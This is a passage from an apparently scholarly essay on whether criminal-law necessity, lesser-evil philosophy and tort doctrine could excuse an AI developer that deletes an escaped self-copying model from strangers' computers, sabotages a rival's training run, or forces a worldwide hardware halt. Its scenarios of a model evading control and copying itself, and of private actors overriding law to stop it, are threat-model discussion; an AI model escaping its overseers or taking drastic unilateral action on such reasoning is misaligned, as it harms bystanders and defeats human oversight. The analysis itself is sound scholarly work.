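English law moved away from the strict rule in September 2000, when the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate two baby girls, whom the judges called Jodie and Mary, in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001). Mary's heart and lungs did not work, and she was alive only because Jodie's heart pumped blood for both. Without surgery, the strain would probably kill both girls within three to six months. Separation would give Jodie a good chance of a fairly normal life but would kill Mary within minutes. The parents, devout Catholics, refused to consent. The surgeons operated that November, and Jodie survived but Mary died.

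The three judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice Ward thought that the doctors owed a legal duty to each girl and could not fulfill both duties, so the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. He also compared the operation to self-defense, because Mary was killing her sister "as surely as a slow drip of poison", although she was not at fault. He pointed out that the law allows people to kill a six-year-old who is shooting other children in a playground, even though a child that young is too young to commit a crime.

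Lord Justice Brooke concluded that Coleridge's questions did not rule out the necessity defense, because nobody had to choose a victim. He discussed an incident during the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, when dozens of people in the water were trying to reach a rope ladder. A young man, petrified by cold or fear, had blocked it for at least ten minutes. An army corporal ordered others to push him off, and nobody saw him again. The young man was blameless, but nobody had to select him from the group, because he was the one keeping the others from safety.

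Ward limited the ruling to cases in which one person cannot live unless a second dies, the second person's continued existence will soon kill the first, and the second could never survive independently. Few people killed by a worldwide halt would meet these conditions. A patient who depends on a hospital's computers is not causing an AI catastrophe, and might live for decades if the computers kept running. Brooke also expected that doctors would nearly always have time to present the facts to a court before operating, whereas a developer that acted in secret would be asking for approval only after people had died.

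The escaped-model case more closely resembles the ladder case. The owners of the infected computers are blameless, but the copy is running on their machines and cannot be deleted anywhere else. As long as deletion damages only software, the developer can rely on this resemblance without defending a killing.

### The hijacked aircraft

In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, struck down a provision of the country's Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if somebody was going to use it as a weapon against people on the ground. The court did so because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in such an emergency, and because shooting down a plane with innocent people aboard would violate their right to life and their human dignity.

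The judges reasoned that the passengers and crew of a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens to them, so if the state killed them, it would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to rescue others. The court rejected the argument by the government's supporters that the passengers were doomed anyway. It held that the constitution protects a life equally however little of it remains, and that officials on the ground could seldom be sure the passengers would die. A pilots' association had told the judges that people would usually have to guess at the hijackers' aims until the end. The court also called the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down a "preposterous fiction".

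Brooke had written a few years earlier that bringing down a pilotless aircraft on waste ground could be justified if it was out of control and heading for a town, because the people inside were "destined to die". The two views are hard to reconcile, although Brooke assumed the deaths were certain and the German judges did not.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only attackers, would not violate human dignity, since the attackers could save themselves by surrendering. Even then, according to statements submitted to the court, the military should not shoot if falling debris was certain to injure or kill people in a densely populated area. Those people are in much the same position as bystanders in the worldwide-halt case, because their deaths would not help stop the attack.

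The court did not decide whether someone who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime. Many German scholars would excuse such a person without calling the act lawful. The court also left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives to defeat an attack meant to destroy the state and its legal order. A developer could argue that human extinction is a worse danger than the end of a state. But the judges were discussing what citizens might owe their community when it is under organized attack, and a private company would have trouble relying on that duty.

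### Lesser-evil justification

Philosophers call an argument like the one about the dike a lesser-evil justification. *Lesser-Evil Justifications* (Gordon-Solmon and Pummer, 2022) defines it as a justification for acting against someone's rights when doing so prevents harm that is great enough relative to the strength of those rights. In the paper's standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A passerby can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one trapped workman. Most people think the passerby may do so. Cohan mentions a real case from 2003, in which railroad officials in Los Angeles County sent a runaway freight train onto a side track to keep it from reaching downtown, knowing it would probably derail.

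The harm prevented usually has to be much greater than the harm done. If killing one person were permissible whenever it saved two, anyone could be killed for a slightly greater benefit to others, which is what a right is supposed to prevent. The required margin depends on the strength of the right. The hiker needs only a modest reason to break a lock, because the owner's right to the lock is weak compared with a right not to be killed. For the trolley, Gordon-Solmon and Pummer suggest, only as an illustration, that saving three people might be enough to justify killing one.

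The margin also depends on how the victim dies. Judith Jarvis Thomson compared the passerby with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. The numbers are the same, yet almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it. A common explanation is that the surgeon would be using the young man as a means, while the workman's death is only a side effect, because the passerby could save the five even if the side track were empty. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think that killing someone as a means can also be justified, but only to save far more people. They suppose that pushing the workman in front of the trolley might be justified only if it saved 100 lives.

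Another explanation is that the passerby only redirects an existing danger. Frances Kamm (2024) asks whether someone might be allowed to divert a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city to a small town, even if killing the townspeople in some other way to save the city would be wrong. An example from Philippa Foot, who devised the original trolley case, helps separate this explanation from the previous one. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release deadly fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death would be only a side effect, but Foot still thought the hospital must not make the gas. If she was right, the fact that the death is a side effect is not enough to justify the act, and it matters that the hospital would be creating a new danger.

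These distinctions are less secure than their long history suggests. Thomson herself later decided that the passerby may not turn the trolley. If he would not turn it on himself to save the five, she argued, he cannot decently turn it on the workman. Her argument would also count against a developer's directors killing innocent people to prevent a catastrophe, unless the directors were willing to be among the dead.

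### How much has to be at stake

Many philosophers who believe in strict rights also think that those rights give way when enough is at stake. This view is called threshold deontology, deontology being the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. A threshold deontologist might say that torturing an innocent person to save two others would be wrong, but that torturing him to save a whole city might not be. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who defends the view, compares the prohibition to a dam that holds back all the water until it rises above the top, and then some of it spills over.

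Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If it is 1,000 lives, someone has to explain why it is not 900 or 2,000. A threshold also has strange effects just below it. Suppose 999 people are in danger and killing one innocent person would save them all. The killing is forbidden, but it would become permissible if somebody dragged one more person into danger. Endangering that person would then seem like a good deed, because everybody in danger could be saved.

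Moore replies that the lack of an exact number is no more troubling here than it is for heaps, which exist even though nobody can say how many stones make one. This is a fair answer to the complaint about arbitrary numbers, but it does less to explain why dragging another person into danger should change what is permissible. Even if the threshold is vague, someone can bring the act closer to being permissible by putting more people at risk.

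Human extinction would kill 8 billion people, which exceeds any threshold that anyone is likely to propose, so the exact threshold matters much less than the probability. The usual examples assume that the deaths are certain unless somebody acts. If a threshold of a million lives refers to expected lives, a 0.0125 percent chance of extinction is enough to reach it, and the prohibition on killing would provide little protection against anyone with an alarming theory. If the catastrophe has to be nearly certain, the prohibition remains meaningful, but it would also forbid killing one person to remove a 10 percent risk to everyone alive, which is hard to accept.

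### Whether the act could be a duty

Most philosophers who accept lesser-evil justifications think that the passerby may turn the trolley but does not have to. Helen Frowe, in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, argues that he ordinarily must. She treats the case as a rescue, and people have to rescue others when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or sacrificing too much themselves. Turning the trolley, if justified, does not violate the workman's rights, and pulling a switch is only a small burden for the passerby, so he has to pull it.

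Gordon-Solmon and Pummer reply that the reasons for and against killing the workman may be too different to compare precisely. In their example, a person is torn between careers in corporate law and philosophy. A slightly higher salary would settle a choice between two similar law firms, but it need not settle the choice between these careers. Similarly, five lives might roughly balance the workman's right not to be killed, and so might six, which would leave the passerby free to choose. *Must we turn the trolley?* (Lillehammer 2023) also argues that turning the trolley is optional.

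This dispute matters less as the numbers grow. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer agree that the passerby would have to turn the trolley if doing so saved enough people, and suggest that 100 should be enough. If a worldwide halt would kill 100,000 people but save billions, both sides could conclude that the developer had a duty to carry it out, unless it demanded too great a sacrifice from the developer. Life in prison might be too much to demand for saving five lives, but probably not for saving billions.

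That conclusion should make people more cautious about the premises. A developer that thinks it is permitted to act can still hold back out of doubt, but one that thinks it is obliged to act will see hesitation as a failure. Criminal law avoids this problem because the necessity defense permits people to break the law without requiring them to.

### Whether the victims may fight back

Suppose a worldwide halt is justified, and a hospital's staff learn that it will shut down the machines keeping some of their patients alive. If the staff are permitted to prevent the halt, the developer and the staff could each try to stop the other without either doing wrong.

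American criminal law mostly has the opposite rule. Robinson and colleagues found that a person generally may not use force against someone whose own force is objectively justified. This rule makes sense because if the law allowed one person to act and another to stop him, the outcome would depend on which of them was stronger. Successful resistance would also bring about the greater harm. Anyone who thinks the halt is right presumably wants it to succeed, and so has a reason to want the hospital's resistance to fail.

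But the patients have done nothing to lose their right to life. The developer's reasons may outweigh that right without canceling it, which is also why the developer might still owe their families compensation. Morality does not usually require people to die for five strangers, so it would be odd if the patients had to let someone else sacrifice them. Ward's playground example also supports their right to defend themselves. If people may defend themselves against a child who does not understand what he is doing, it is hard to see why the patients may not do so against a company that does. Philosophers who write about war discuss a pilot who is justified in bombing a weapons factory even though the blast will kill a few villagers nearby, and many think the villagers may shoot at the plane.

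The right to resist must have limits. If the trolley is already heading for the workman, he probably has no right to send it back toward the five, because he would be killing five people to save himself. Jamming the switch beforehand seems easier to defend, since he would only be preventing someone from diverting the danger onto him. By the same reasoning, the hospital would have a good case for locking the developer out of its computers, and a weaker one for killing the developer's engineers. If the patients' survival would actually lead to billions of deaths, even locking the developer out becomes harder to justify.

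The hospital's staff would seldom know that the halt was justified. They would see a stranger disabling their equipment. Under the Model Penal Code, whether people may use defensive force depends largely on what they believe is happening, so an honest mistake could protect the staff from conviction. If the developer had only an excuse, or was wrong about the danger, most American jurisdictions would let the staff resist anyway.

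The possibility of resistance, some of it from governments with armies, also makes the halt harder to justify. The developer could not treat people defending their hospital as criminals, and any force it used against them would need a separate justification. It would be hurting them because they stood in its way, not as a side effect of the halt.

### The worldwide halt

A worldwide halt would harm the owners of the hardware and the people who rely on it. Some owners would be competing developers, who have a weaker complaint about losing their chips because they are helping to create the danger. Others would be hospitals, banks and shops that have never trained an AI model. Most of those who died would be patients and other people who depended on a service without knowing what hardware it ran on.

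These deaths would normally be a side effect, since the halt would work just as well if every patient survived. But if the developer was counting on the deaths to frighten governments into banning advanced AI, the victims would be a means of persuasion, and the developer would need a far stronger justification.

Even as a side effect, the deaths are harder to justify than the workman's. The passerby and the person at the dike each divert an existing threat, a trolley that was going to kill somebody and a flood. The developer creates a new danger by disabling hospital equipment that was not about to fail, so the halt is closer to Foot's poisonous gas. This difference matters most when the catastrophe is unlikely. If a halt cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 8 percent, it would save 1,600 expected lives for every bystander it killed, and most people who accept lesser-evil justifications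 might think that was enough. If it cut the risk from 0.01 percent to 0.008 percent, it would save only 1.6 expected lives for each death. That is less than the three lives Gordon-Solmon and Pummer suggest for the trolley, even before accounting for the new danger.

A developer might answer that trolley cases are the wrong model. Fried (2012) argues in *What does matter?* that principles drawn from these cases cannot settle when people may do useful things that put unidentified strangers at risk, even though such conduct causes nearly all noncriminal harm to others. Governments build highways knowing that some drivers will die on them, and nobody can name those victims in advance. Nobody can name the halt's victims in advance either. But public authorities approve highways, and drivers choose to use them. The developer would also be committing a crime, and Fried sets criminal harm aside.

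A better argument for the developer is that a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the bystanders too, so the halt might be in their own interest. *The Trolley Problem and Aggression* discusses a similar proposal by Guido Pincione, that a passerby may turn the trolley if, beforehand, this is in the interest of each person who might be threatened, because it gives each of them the best chance of surviving. The workman and the five might all have agreed to this rule before they knew who would be on which track.

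On average, the halt passes this test easily. If it kills 100,000 of 8 billion people, a person chosen at random has a 1 in 80,000 chance of dying in it. Lowering the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 8 percent raises the same person's chance of surviving by 2 percentage points. But the deaths would not be random. Suppose that all 100,000 come from a group of a million patients who depend on the hardware. Each faces a 10 percent chance of dying in the halt, in return for a risk of dying in a catastrophe that is about 2 points lower. They would be right to refuse. The developer may not know their names, but both it and the patients can tell what kind of people are in danger. Some of the patients are also old or very ill, and might have died before the catastrophe anyway.

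If catastrophe were nearly certain and the halt would probably prevent it, the halt could improve even the patients' chances of survival. The developer could then also argue, as supporters of the German aviation law did, that the victims were doomed anyway. At a 10 percent risk, that argument is false, because the patients would have survived nine times out of ten. Even at a very high risk, the German Federal Constitutional Court would reject it, and the finding that Parker would probably have died first did not help Dudley and Stephens.

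The developer could make the halt easier to defend by warning hospitals in time for them to move their patients or find other equipment. English courts, following Stephen's conditions, would ask whether the developer had done more harm than was reasonably necessary. But a warning would also reach competitors and governments, who could protect their hardware. If the developer kept quiet for that reason, some patients would die because keeping them uninformed helped the plan, even though their deaths would not help it.

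## Dangers the developer helped create and choices legislatures have made

Nearly every American jurisdiction that has addressed the question refuses or limits the necessity defense when the defendant is to blame for the emergency. A majority also refuse it when the legislature has already chosen between the competing harms. Either rule can defeat a defense that meets every other requirement. A hiker who read a storm warning, set out in light clothes anyway, and broke into a cabin for shelter might lose the defense because the emergency was partly her own fault. She might also lose it if a statute closed the cabin to everyone, even in storms, because lawmakers would already have weighed hikers' safety against whatever the closure protects. An AI developer is unusually exposed to both rules because it builds the kind of system it fears and legislatures have begun to regulate that work.

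### How much fault is too much

New York has one of the simplest rules. The emergency must have arisen "through no fault of the actor" (New York State Senate, *Justification; generally*), so any fault defeats the defense against every charge. In *People v. Lemmo* (Counsel Stack), a driver had fled from the police. The appeals court agreed that the jury should not consider justification, because even the driver's own explanation of his flight did not make him blameless for the situation. DeGirolami (2009) surveyed the states in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils* and found New York's position the most common.

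In California, the defendant must prove that he did not substantially contribute to the emergency, and the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction does not mention blame. Suppose that a model escapes through a security software flaw that no expert knew about. The developer could argue in New York that it had done nothing wrong, but in California it would have to argue that building and running the model did not substantially contribute to its escape, which few juries would believe.

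Wisconsin's statute is stricter still. It covers only pressure from "natural physical forces", which the state's highest court has read to exclude dangers that people create. A runaway computer program would probably not qualify, whoever wrote it.

The Model Penal Code rejects rules that deny the necessity defense to anyone who contributed to the emergency. Its commentary points out that such a rule would deny the defense to a man who speeds to get his pregnant wife to the hospital. Section 3.02(2) instead removes the defense only for crimes of recklessness or negligence, so that courts do not convict a merely careless person of a crime that requires purpose.

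Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, found several faults in this section of the Code. In his example, a camper's defective muffler starts a forest fire, and the camper burns a farmer's field as a firebreak to save a nearby town. The Code does not specify what the camper must have been careless about. He may have known that the muffler was broken without realizing that it could throw sparks, or known about the sparks without expecting a fire to threaten a town. The section also leaves out people who create an emergency on purpose, so read literally, it lets an arsonist who set the forest fire keep the full defense for burning the field, while the careless camper loses part of it. DeGirolami thinks courts should read the Code to bar the defense whenever the defendant's fault in creating the emergency matches the fault that the charge requires. He found no jurisdiction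 that knowingly allows the defense to someone who created the emergency on purpose.

### Robinson's proposal

Robinson would let the camper keep the defense for burning the field, however the forest fire began. The state would instead punish him for starting the forest fire, based on his state of mind about the field at the time. If he started the fire as a pretext for destroying the field, he would be guilty of destroying it intentionally. If he only knew that somebody might have to burn the field, he would be guilty of destroying it recklessly. If he could not reasonably have foreseen any of this, he would be guilty only of whatever crime, if any, he committed by starting the fire.

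Robinson's first reason is that once the fire is burning, everyone wants somebody to make the firebreak to protect the town, and threatening the camper with prison for making it may discourage him. It also seems odd to call the camper's act a crime when a neighbor who helped him burn the field would be justified. Finally, if the camper's act is unjustified, a farmer who cares more about his crops than about the townspeople may lawfully stop him.

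According to Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, most scholars who have written on the problem support the proposal, although courts and legislatures mostly bar the defense. Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no real puzzle, because a person can be blameless for a later act but at fault for an earlier one, and the law can judge each separately. He thinks the Model Penal Code comes close to doing this.

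DeGirolami defends a limited bar with an example based on an appeal he argued as a prosecutor in Massachusetts. After a night of drinking, Joe may have stabbed Jane in the head with a broken bottle. Nobody can find a phone or a neighbor to help, so Joe, still drunk, drives her to the hospital. Driving her is the right thing to do, but DeGirolami thinks most people would hesitate to call it justified if Joe stabbed her. Calling an act justified means approving of it, and in his view Joe has not earned that approval. He argues that Robinson accepts part of this reasoning, because Robinson would punish a schemer who creates an emergency as a pretext, even though the schemer's later act does just as much good.

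DeGirolami would therefore presume that the defense is unavailable to a person who knowingly or recklessly committed a crime that directly caused the emergency. The defendant could rebut the presumption with some evidence that the evil he avoided "clearly and substantially outweighed" the one he chose, and the prosecution would then have to disprove the defense. This exception works well in drunk-driving cases, but in an AI case it might leave the presumption with little effect, because a developer could nearly always produce some evidence that the catastrophe it feared was far worse than its crime.

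### The escaped model

In the escaped-model case, the developer created the danger, so the outcome depends on how the model escaped and where the trial takes place. The table is based on a charge of intentionally entering strangers' computers and deleting data.

| Rule | Nobody could have foreseen the escape | The developer was careless | The directors ignored a known risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Defense available | Barred | Barred |
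| California | Barred if the developer contributed substantially | Barred if the developer contributed substantially | Barred if the developer contributed substantially |
| Model Penal Code | Available | Available, because the charge requires intent | Available, because the charge requires intent |
| Robinson | Available | Available, with possible punishment for the carelessness | Available, with possible punishment for the recklessness |
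| DeGirolami | Available | Available | Presumptively barred if running the model was a crime |

The Model Penal Code is less clear about crimes that require different mental states for different elements. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally and cause damage recklessly. If a state that follows the Code has a similar crime, its courts would have to decide whether recklessness is enough for the crime as a whole. The problem, which Robinson noticed in 1985, is that the Code normally assigns a separate mental state to each element of a crime, but section 3.02(2) treats each crime as though it had only one.

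The people in a company may also not all be to blame for the danger. The engineer who deletes the copies may have joined the week before, long after the directors decided to save money on security. Under New York's rule, the engineer could be without fault even though the directors who ordered the deletion were at fault. An outside security firm that did the same work would have an even stronger claim to be without fault. Barring the defense for those at fault might therefore lead developers to hire others to commit the crime, although that would not protect directors who ordered it.

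The main argument against barring the defense is that doing so removes a reason for developers to repair their own mistakes. The developer knows the escaped model better than anyone and is probably best able to find it. If deleting the copies could send its staff to prison, while silence might go unnoticed, it may be tempted to keep quiet. The eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui raised a moral version of this argument when he asked whether a man who had wasted his money should be left to starve for it.

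A developer is less likely to stay silent than it may seem, because a person who creates a danger often has a legal duty to remove it. Joe could face a manslaughter charge if he let Jane bleed to death, and Robinson's camper could be liable if he let the town burn. Similarly, a developer that did nothing could be responsible for what its model went on to do, and might have to pay for the damage. But the threat of liability deters a developer only if somebody can trace the harm to it, and has little effect if the harm is so great that no court survives to hear the case.

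A generous defense also gives a developer slightly less reason to spend money on containing its model, because the developer knows it may lawfully break into computers to recover the model if it escapes. Robinson's proposal addresses this by punishing the earlier carelessness, but it works only if that carelessness is a crime. Most computer-intrusion crimes require intent, so a developer that was merely careless about an escape might not be guilty of anything. If legislatures want Robinson's approach to work for AI, they would need to make it a crime to be reckless in containing a dangerous model.

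### Whether competing counts as contributing

In the rival-run case, the developer may have contributed to the danger even though a competitor is building the system it fears. It may have published the methods the competitor is using, trained the competitor's senior staff, or released a product that persuaded investors to fund the new run. Prosecutors could argue that a company that helped start a race should not be excused for sabotaging a competitor.

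DeGirolami's test would usually favor the developer. It counts earlier conduct against a defendant only if that conduct was a crime, and building AI systems is generally legal. A Mississippi court suggested that a man who drove his sick girlfriend to the hospital after drinking might be at fault for the emergency. DeGirolami criticizes this because drinking is not a crime and had not caused her illness. His test also requires that the emergency would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct, and that the link between them not be "too remote or accidental". The danger from the competitor's model also depends on the competitor's own decision to train it, and criminal law often treats another person's free choice as breaking the chain of causation.

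New York's and California's rules do not expressly require the earlier conduct to be criminal, so the developer would be less safe there. Its best argument would be that the competitor would have trained the model anyway. That may be true, but every company in a race of five could say the same, and none of them would then be responsible for the race. California's word "substantially" gives a jury more room to reject that argument. A developer that had only published one paper five years earlier would have contributed very little, but one that had announced a launch date to hurry its competitor, knowing that the competitor would skip safety tests to keep up, would have contributed much more.

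The answer also depends on how the developer describes the emergency. The developer may have played only a small part in one unusually dangerous training run, but it is one of the main causes of the race itself. In the worldwide-halt case, it would have to describe the race as the emergency, because nothing else could explain why it disabled everyone's hardware. Even under the Model Penal Code, a developer that had recklessly sped up the race would then lose the defense against a manslaughter charge for the bystanders' deaths.

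### When a legislature has settled the question

Section 3.02(1) of the Model Penal Code has two clauses on legislative choice, and the Hawaii State Legislature copied both. Under clause (b), the necessity defense is unavailable if the Code or another law defining the offense has an exception or defense for "the specific situation involved". For example, if a statute let pharmacists dispense three days' medicine without a prescription in an emergency, a pharmacist who gave a patient a month's supply could not plead necessity for the rest, because the legislature had considered such emergencies and set a limit. Clause (c) excludes the defense if a legislative purpose to exclude it "plainly" appears in some other way.

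The leading federal case is *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001). California voters had legalized medical marijuana in 1996, and the cooperative, which had a physician as medical director and registered nurses on duty, supplied it to patients whose doctors approved. Federal law still prohibited the drug, so the government obtained an injunction. The cooperative openly ignored it and argued that its patients needed marijuana to relieve severe pain. The Ninth Circuit accepted that medical necessity could be a defense.

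The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Thomas wrote that a necessity defense cannot succeed when the legislature has already made a "determination of values". Congress had put marijuana in the most restricted class of drugs, treated it as having no accepted medical use, and allowed an exception only for government-approved research. The cooperative argued that Congress had never expressly abolished the defense. Thomas answered that it did not have to, partly because the Court had never upheld a necessity defense to a federal crime and partly because the social balancing involved was "better left to Congress". He also called it an open question whether federal courts may recognize the defense without a statute.

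All eight participating justices agreed on the result, but three objected to the breadth of the opinion. Justice Stevens thought the Court should have decided only that distributors have no such defense. He would have left open whether it was available to a seriously ill patient who had no other way to avoid starvation or extraordinary suffering.

A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against a developer charged with computer intrusion. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act expressly exempts authorized investigative, protective and intelligence work by government agencies, but not the work of private companies that want to stop a dangerous program. Bills proposed in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have given hacking victims a defense for taking certain measures on an intruder's computer, but neither passed. Congress has apparently considered who may enter other people's computers for protection,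 and has so far allowed only the government to do so.

This argument is too broad. Burglary laws do not apply to police officers with a warrant, but nobody concludes from that exception that a hiker may not break into a cabin to avoid freezing. In *Oakland Cannabis*, Congress had already decided the question the cooperative wanted to reopen, whether marijuana had medical value. The computer crime statute does not address whether deleting an escaped AI model justifies an intrusion. *Oakland Cannabis* would still make a federal judge reluctant to add an exception, and the Court's doubt in that case about whether the defense exists would be a problem in any federal trial.

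### What AI laws have settled

Unlike a computer intrusion law, an AI safety law does not define the crime that the developer would commit, so clause (b) of the Model Penal Code's necessity provision would not normally apply. Prosecutors would have to rely on clause (c) and show that the legislature intended to exclude the defense.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will evade its developer's control and contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Companies that violate the law face civil penalties, but it does not ban the training of any model.

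New York's legislature at first went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to enforce these duties, including by having a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

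The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is weaker than any of these. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. They include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Prosecutors could argue that these measures show lawmakers knew a model might escape control, considered stronger rules, and chose to let companies continue under supervision. On this view, a developer that sabotages a competitor's lawful training run would be replacing the lawmakers' decision with its own. The argument is fairly strong in the worldwide-halt case, because the developer would be imposing on the whole world a ban that legislatures had declined to impose at home.

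This objection is weaker against a claim about one particular system. A legislature that allows dams and requires inspections has accepted some risk that a dam will fail, but it has not decided that a town must be left to flood when one starts to crack. Somebody who illegally opened the cracking dam's floodgates would not be rejecting the legislature's choice, as they would be if they disabled every dam in the country. Similarly, if a developer had good evidence that a competitor's unfinished model was already breaking out, a general permission to train AI models would not settle what anyone could do about it.

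A legislature's silence about an emergency can still be evidence that it chose not to allow an exception. In *Oakland Cannabis*, the Supreme Court refused to treat the lack of a medical exception as an accident, because Congress had regulated drugs in such detail. Silence is stronger evidence when the law is detailed and when lawmakers foresaw the danger, as California's plainly did, since SB 53 mentions loss of control. But the duty to report an incident does not obviously forbid a developer to do anything else about it, any more than a duty to call the fire department forbids breaking down a door. The law could even help the developer show that lawmakers consider loss of control a grave harm.

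Each court would also look mainly to its own legislature. On a federal charge, the court would look at what Congress had decided, and Congress had passed no general AI safety law by late 2026. A California statute cannot show what Congress intended, though it would matter if the developer faced California charges. A German court would have to take account of the EU's rules. German commentators commonly hold that an act is not an "adequate means" under section 34 if the law provides an official procedure for resolving the conflict, and the Commission's powers could count as such a procedure. Those powers would matter much less if the danger was hours away and the Commission could not act in time.

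The accord is poor evidence of a legislative choice because no legislature made it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That may describe the president's policy, but even a nonbinding statement by Congress might not be enough to show a legislative choice. In the marijuana case, the government cited a 1998 resolution in which Congress opposed legalizing the drug for medical use, and the Court found it unnecessary to decide whether the resolution counted. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, which suggests that the government had not made its final choice.

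The accord could hurt a signatory more on the question of prior fault, because internal controls and audits produce records of what a company's directors knew about its models. If an auditor had warned the directors that a model might escape and they ran it anyway, they would have trouble convincing a New York jury that the emergency arose through no fault of theirs.

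## Private necessity in tort and who pays

An AI developer acquitted in criminal court could still owe millions of dollars in damages. The state prosecutes people to punish crimes, while the owner of a damaged computer sues to recover a loss. The owner is not a party to the prosecution and can sue whether or not anyone brings charges. The owner also faces a lower standard of proof, and normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The hiker in the snowstorm could likewise be acquitted and still have to pay for the lock, the firewood and the food.

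Such suits fall under tort law, which deals with harms that people do to each other outside of contracts. Tort law has two necessity doctrines of its own. Private necessity protects people who use or damage someone else's property to save themselves or a few others, but they generally have to pay for the damage. Public necessity protects people who do the same to save a community, and they traditionally pay nothing.

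### Two boats in two storms

In November 1904, Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm came up. He tied his sloop to a dock on an island that belonged to Henry Putnam, and Putnam's caretaker untied it. The storm drove the sloop ashore, destroying it and injuring the family. Ploof sued, and Putnam argued that Ploof would have no claim even if all of this were true.

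Judge Munson (1908), in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam*, rejected that argument for the Supreme Court of Vermont. He wrote that necessity can justify entering land or interfering with goods, and that this applies with "special force" when human life is at stake. Ploof was therefore not a trespasser, and Putnam could be liable for casting him off. Putnam also objected that Ploof had not ruled out tying up to a natural object nearby, but Munson left that question for the trial.

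The 1909 trial ended in an award of $650, according to Vogel (2001) in *Cases in Context*. Vogel also found that the caretaker knew who the Ploofs were and likely acted on their reputation. They were a poor family who lived on their boat and carried firewood for a living, and owners of vacation homes called them pirates and accused them of theft.

In the Minnesota case of *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth on November 27, 1905, when a storm began. By ten that night the wind had reached fifty miles an hour. The ship signaled for a tug, but none could come. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced each line that broke or wore out, sometimes with a thicker one. Waves repeatedly threw the hull against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200, and a jury awarded them $500.

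The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) agreed with the ship's owner that the crew had shown good judgment and that leaving would have been highly imprudent, but it still upheld the award. If the lines had snapped through nobody's fault and the ship had drifted into another dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. But the crew had deliberately held the ship where it would do damage, and so had saved it "at the expense of the dock". The majority compared this to a starving man taking food, who may be morally innocent but should pay for it when he can. Similarly, if the crew had taken a valuable cable they needed from the dock, nobody would doubt that they owed its price.

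Justice Lewis dissented. He argued that, on the majority's reasoning, the ship's owner would have owed nothing if the first lines had held, and he could not see why replacing a broken line should make the owner liable. He also thought that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships to use it accepts the risk of storms. His point about the lines is a good one, because the crew was already using the dock to save the ship before any line broke. But it could equally be a reason to make the owner pay in both situations, and Lewis did not answer the example of the cable.

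Lawyers call the rule from these cases an "incomplete privilege". A person in danger may use someone else's property, the owner may not resist, and the person must pay for any damage. *Ploof* established the first two parts, and *Vincent* added the third. The Minnesota judges wrote in *Vincent* that if Ploof's boat had stayed and damaged the dock, Ploof would have been liable.

The American Law Institute included the privilege in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow but do not have to. *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights* (Cohan, 2007) explains that under section 197, a person may enter land when this is necessary, or reasonably appears to be, to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. If he enters for his own benefit or a third person's, he must pay for the harm he does, unless the owner's wrongdoing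 or carelessness caused the danger. The threatened harm must also be serious enough to justify entering that particular place. It may be reasonable to break a fence to save a drowning dog, but not to break into a house to release the same dog from temporary confinement.

An owner who resists may have to pay damages, as Putnam did. The *Restatement* also allows the person in danger to use reasonable force against the owner, although its drafters admitted they had little direct authority for this.

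### Burning cities

On December 24, 1849, John Geary, San Francisco's chief magistrate, blew up Pascal Surocco's house and store to stop a fire that was spreading through the city. Surocco and his co-plaintiffs were carrying out their goods at the time and might have saved all of them. They sued Geary for $65,000, and a lower court awarded them $7,500.

In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the Supreme Court of California reversed the award. Chief Justice Murray wrote that without a right to destroy houses in the fire's path, "one stubborn person might involve a whole city in ruin". The fire reached the site minutes after the demolition, so the house would have burned anyway, and waiting for owners to remove their goods would often make demolition useless. The plaintiffs relied on the state constitution, which required compensation when the government took property for public use, but Murray replied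 that the demolition was not a government taking. He followed the New Jersey case *American Print Works v. Lawrence* (1847), which treated destroying buildings to stop a fire as a natural right of individuals, separate from the state's power to take property.

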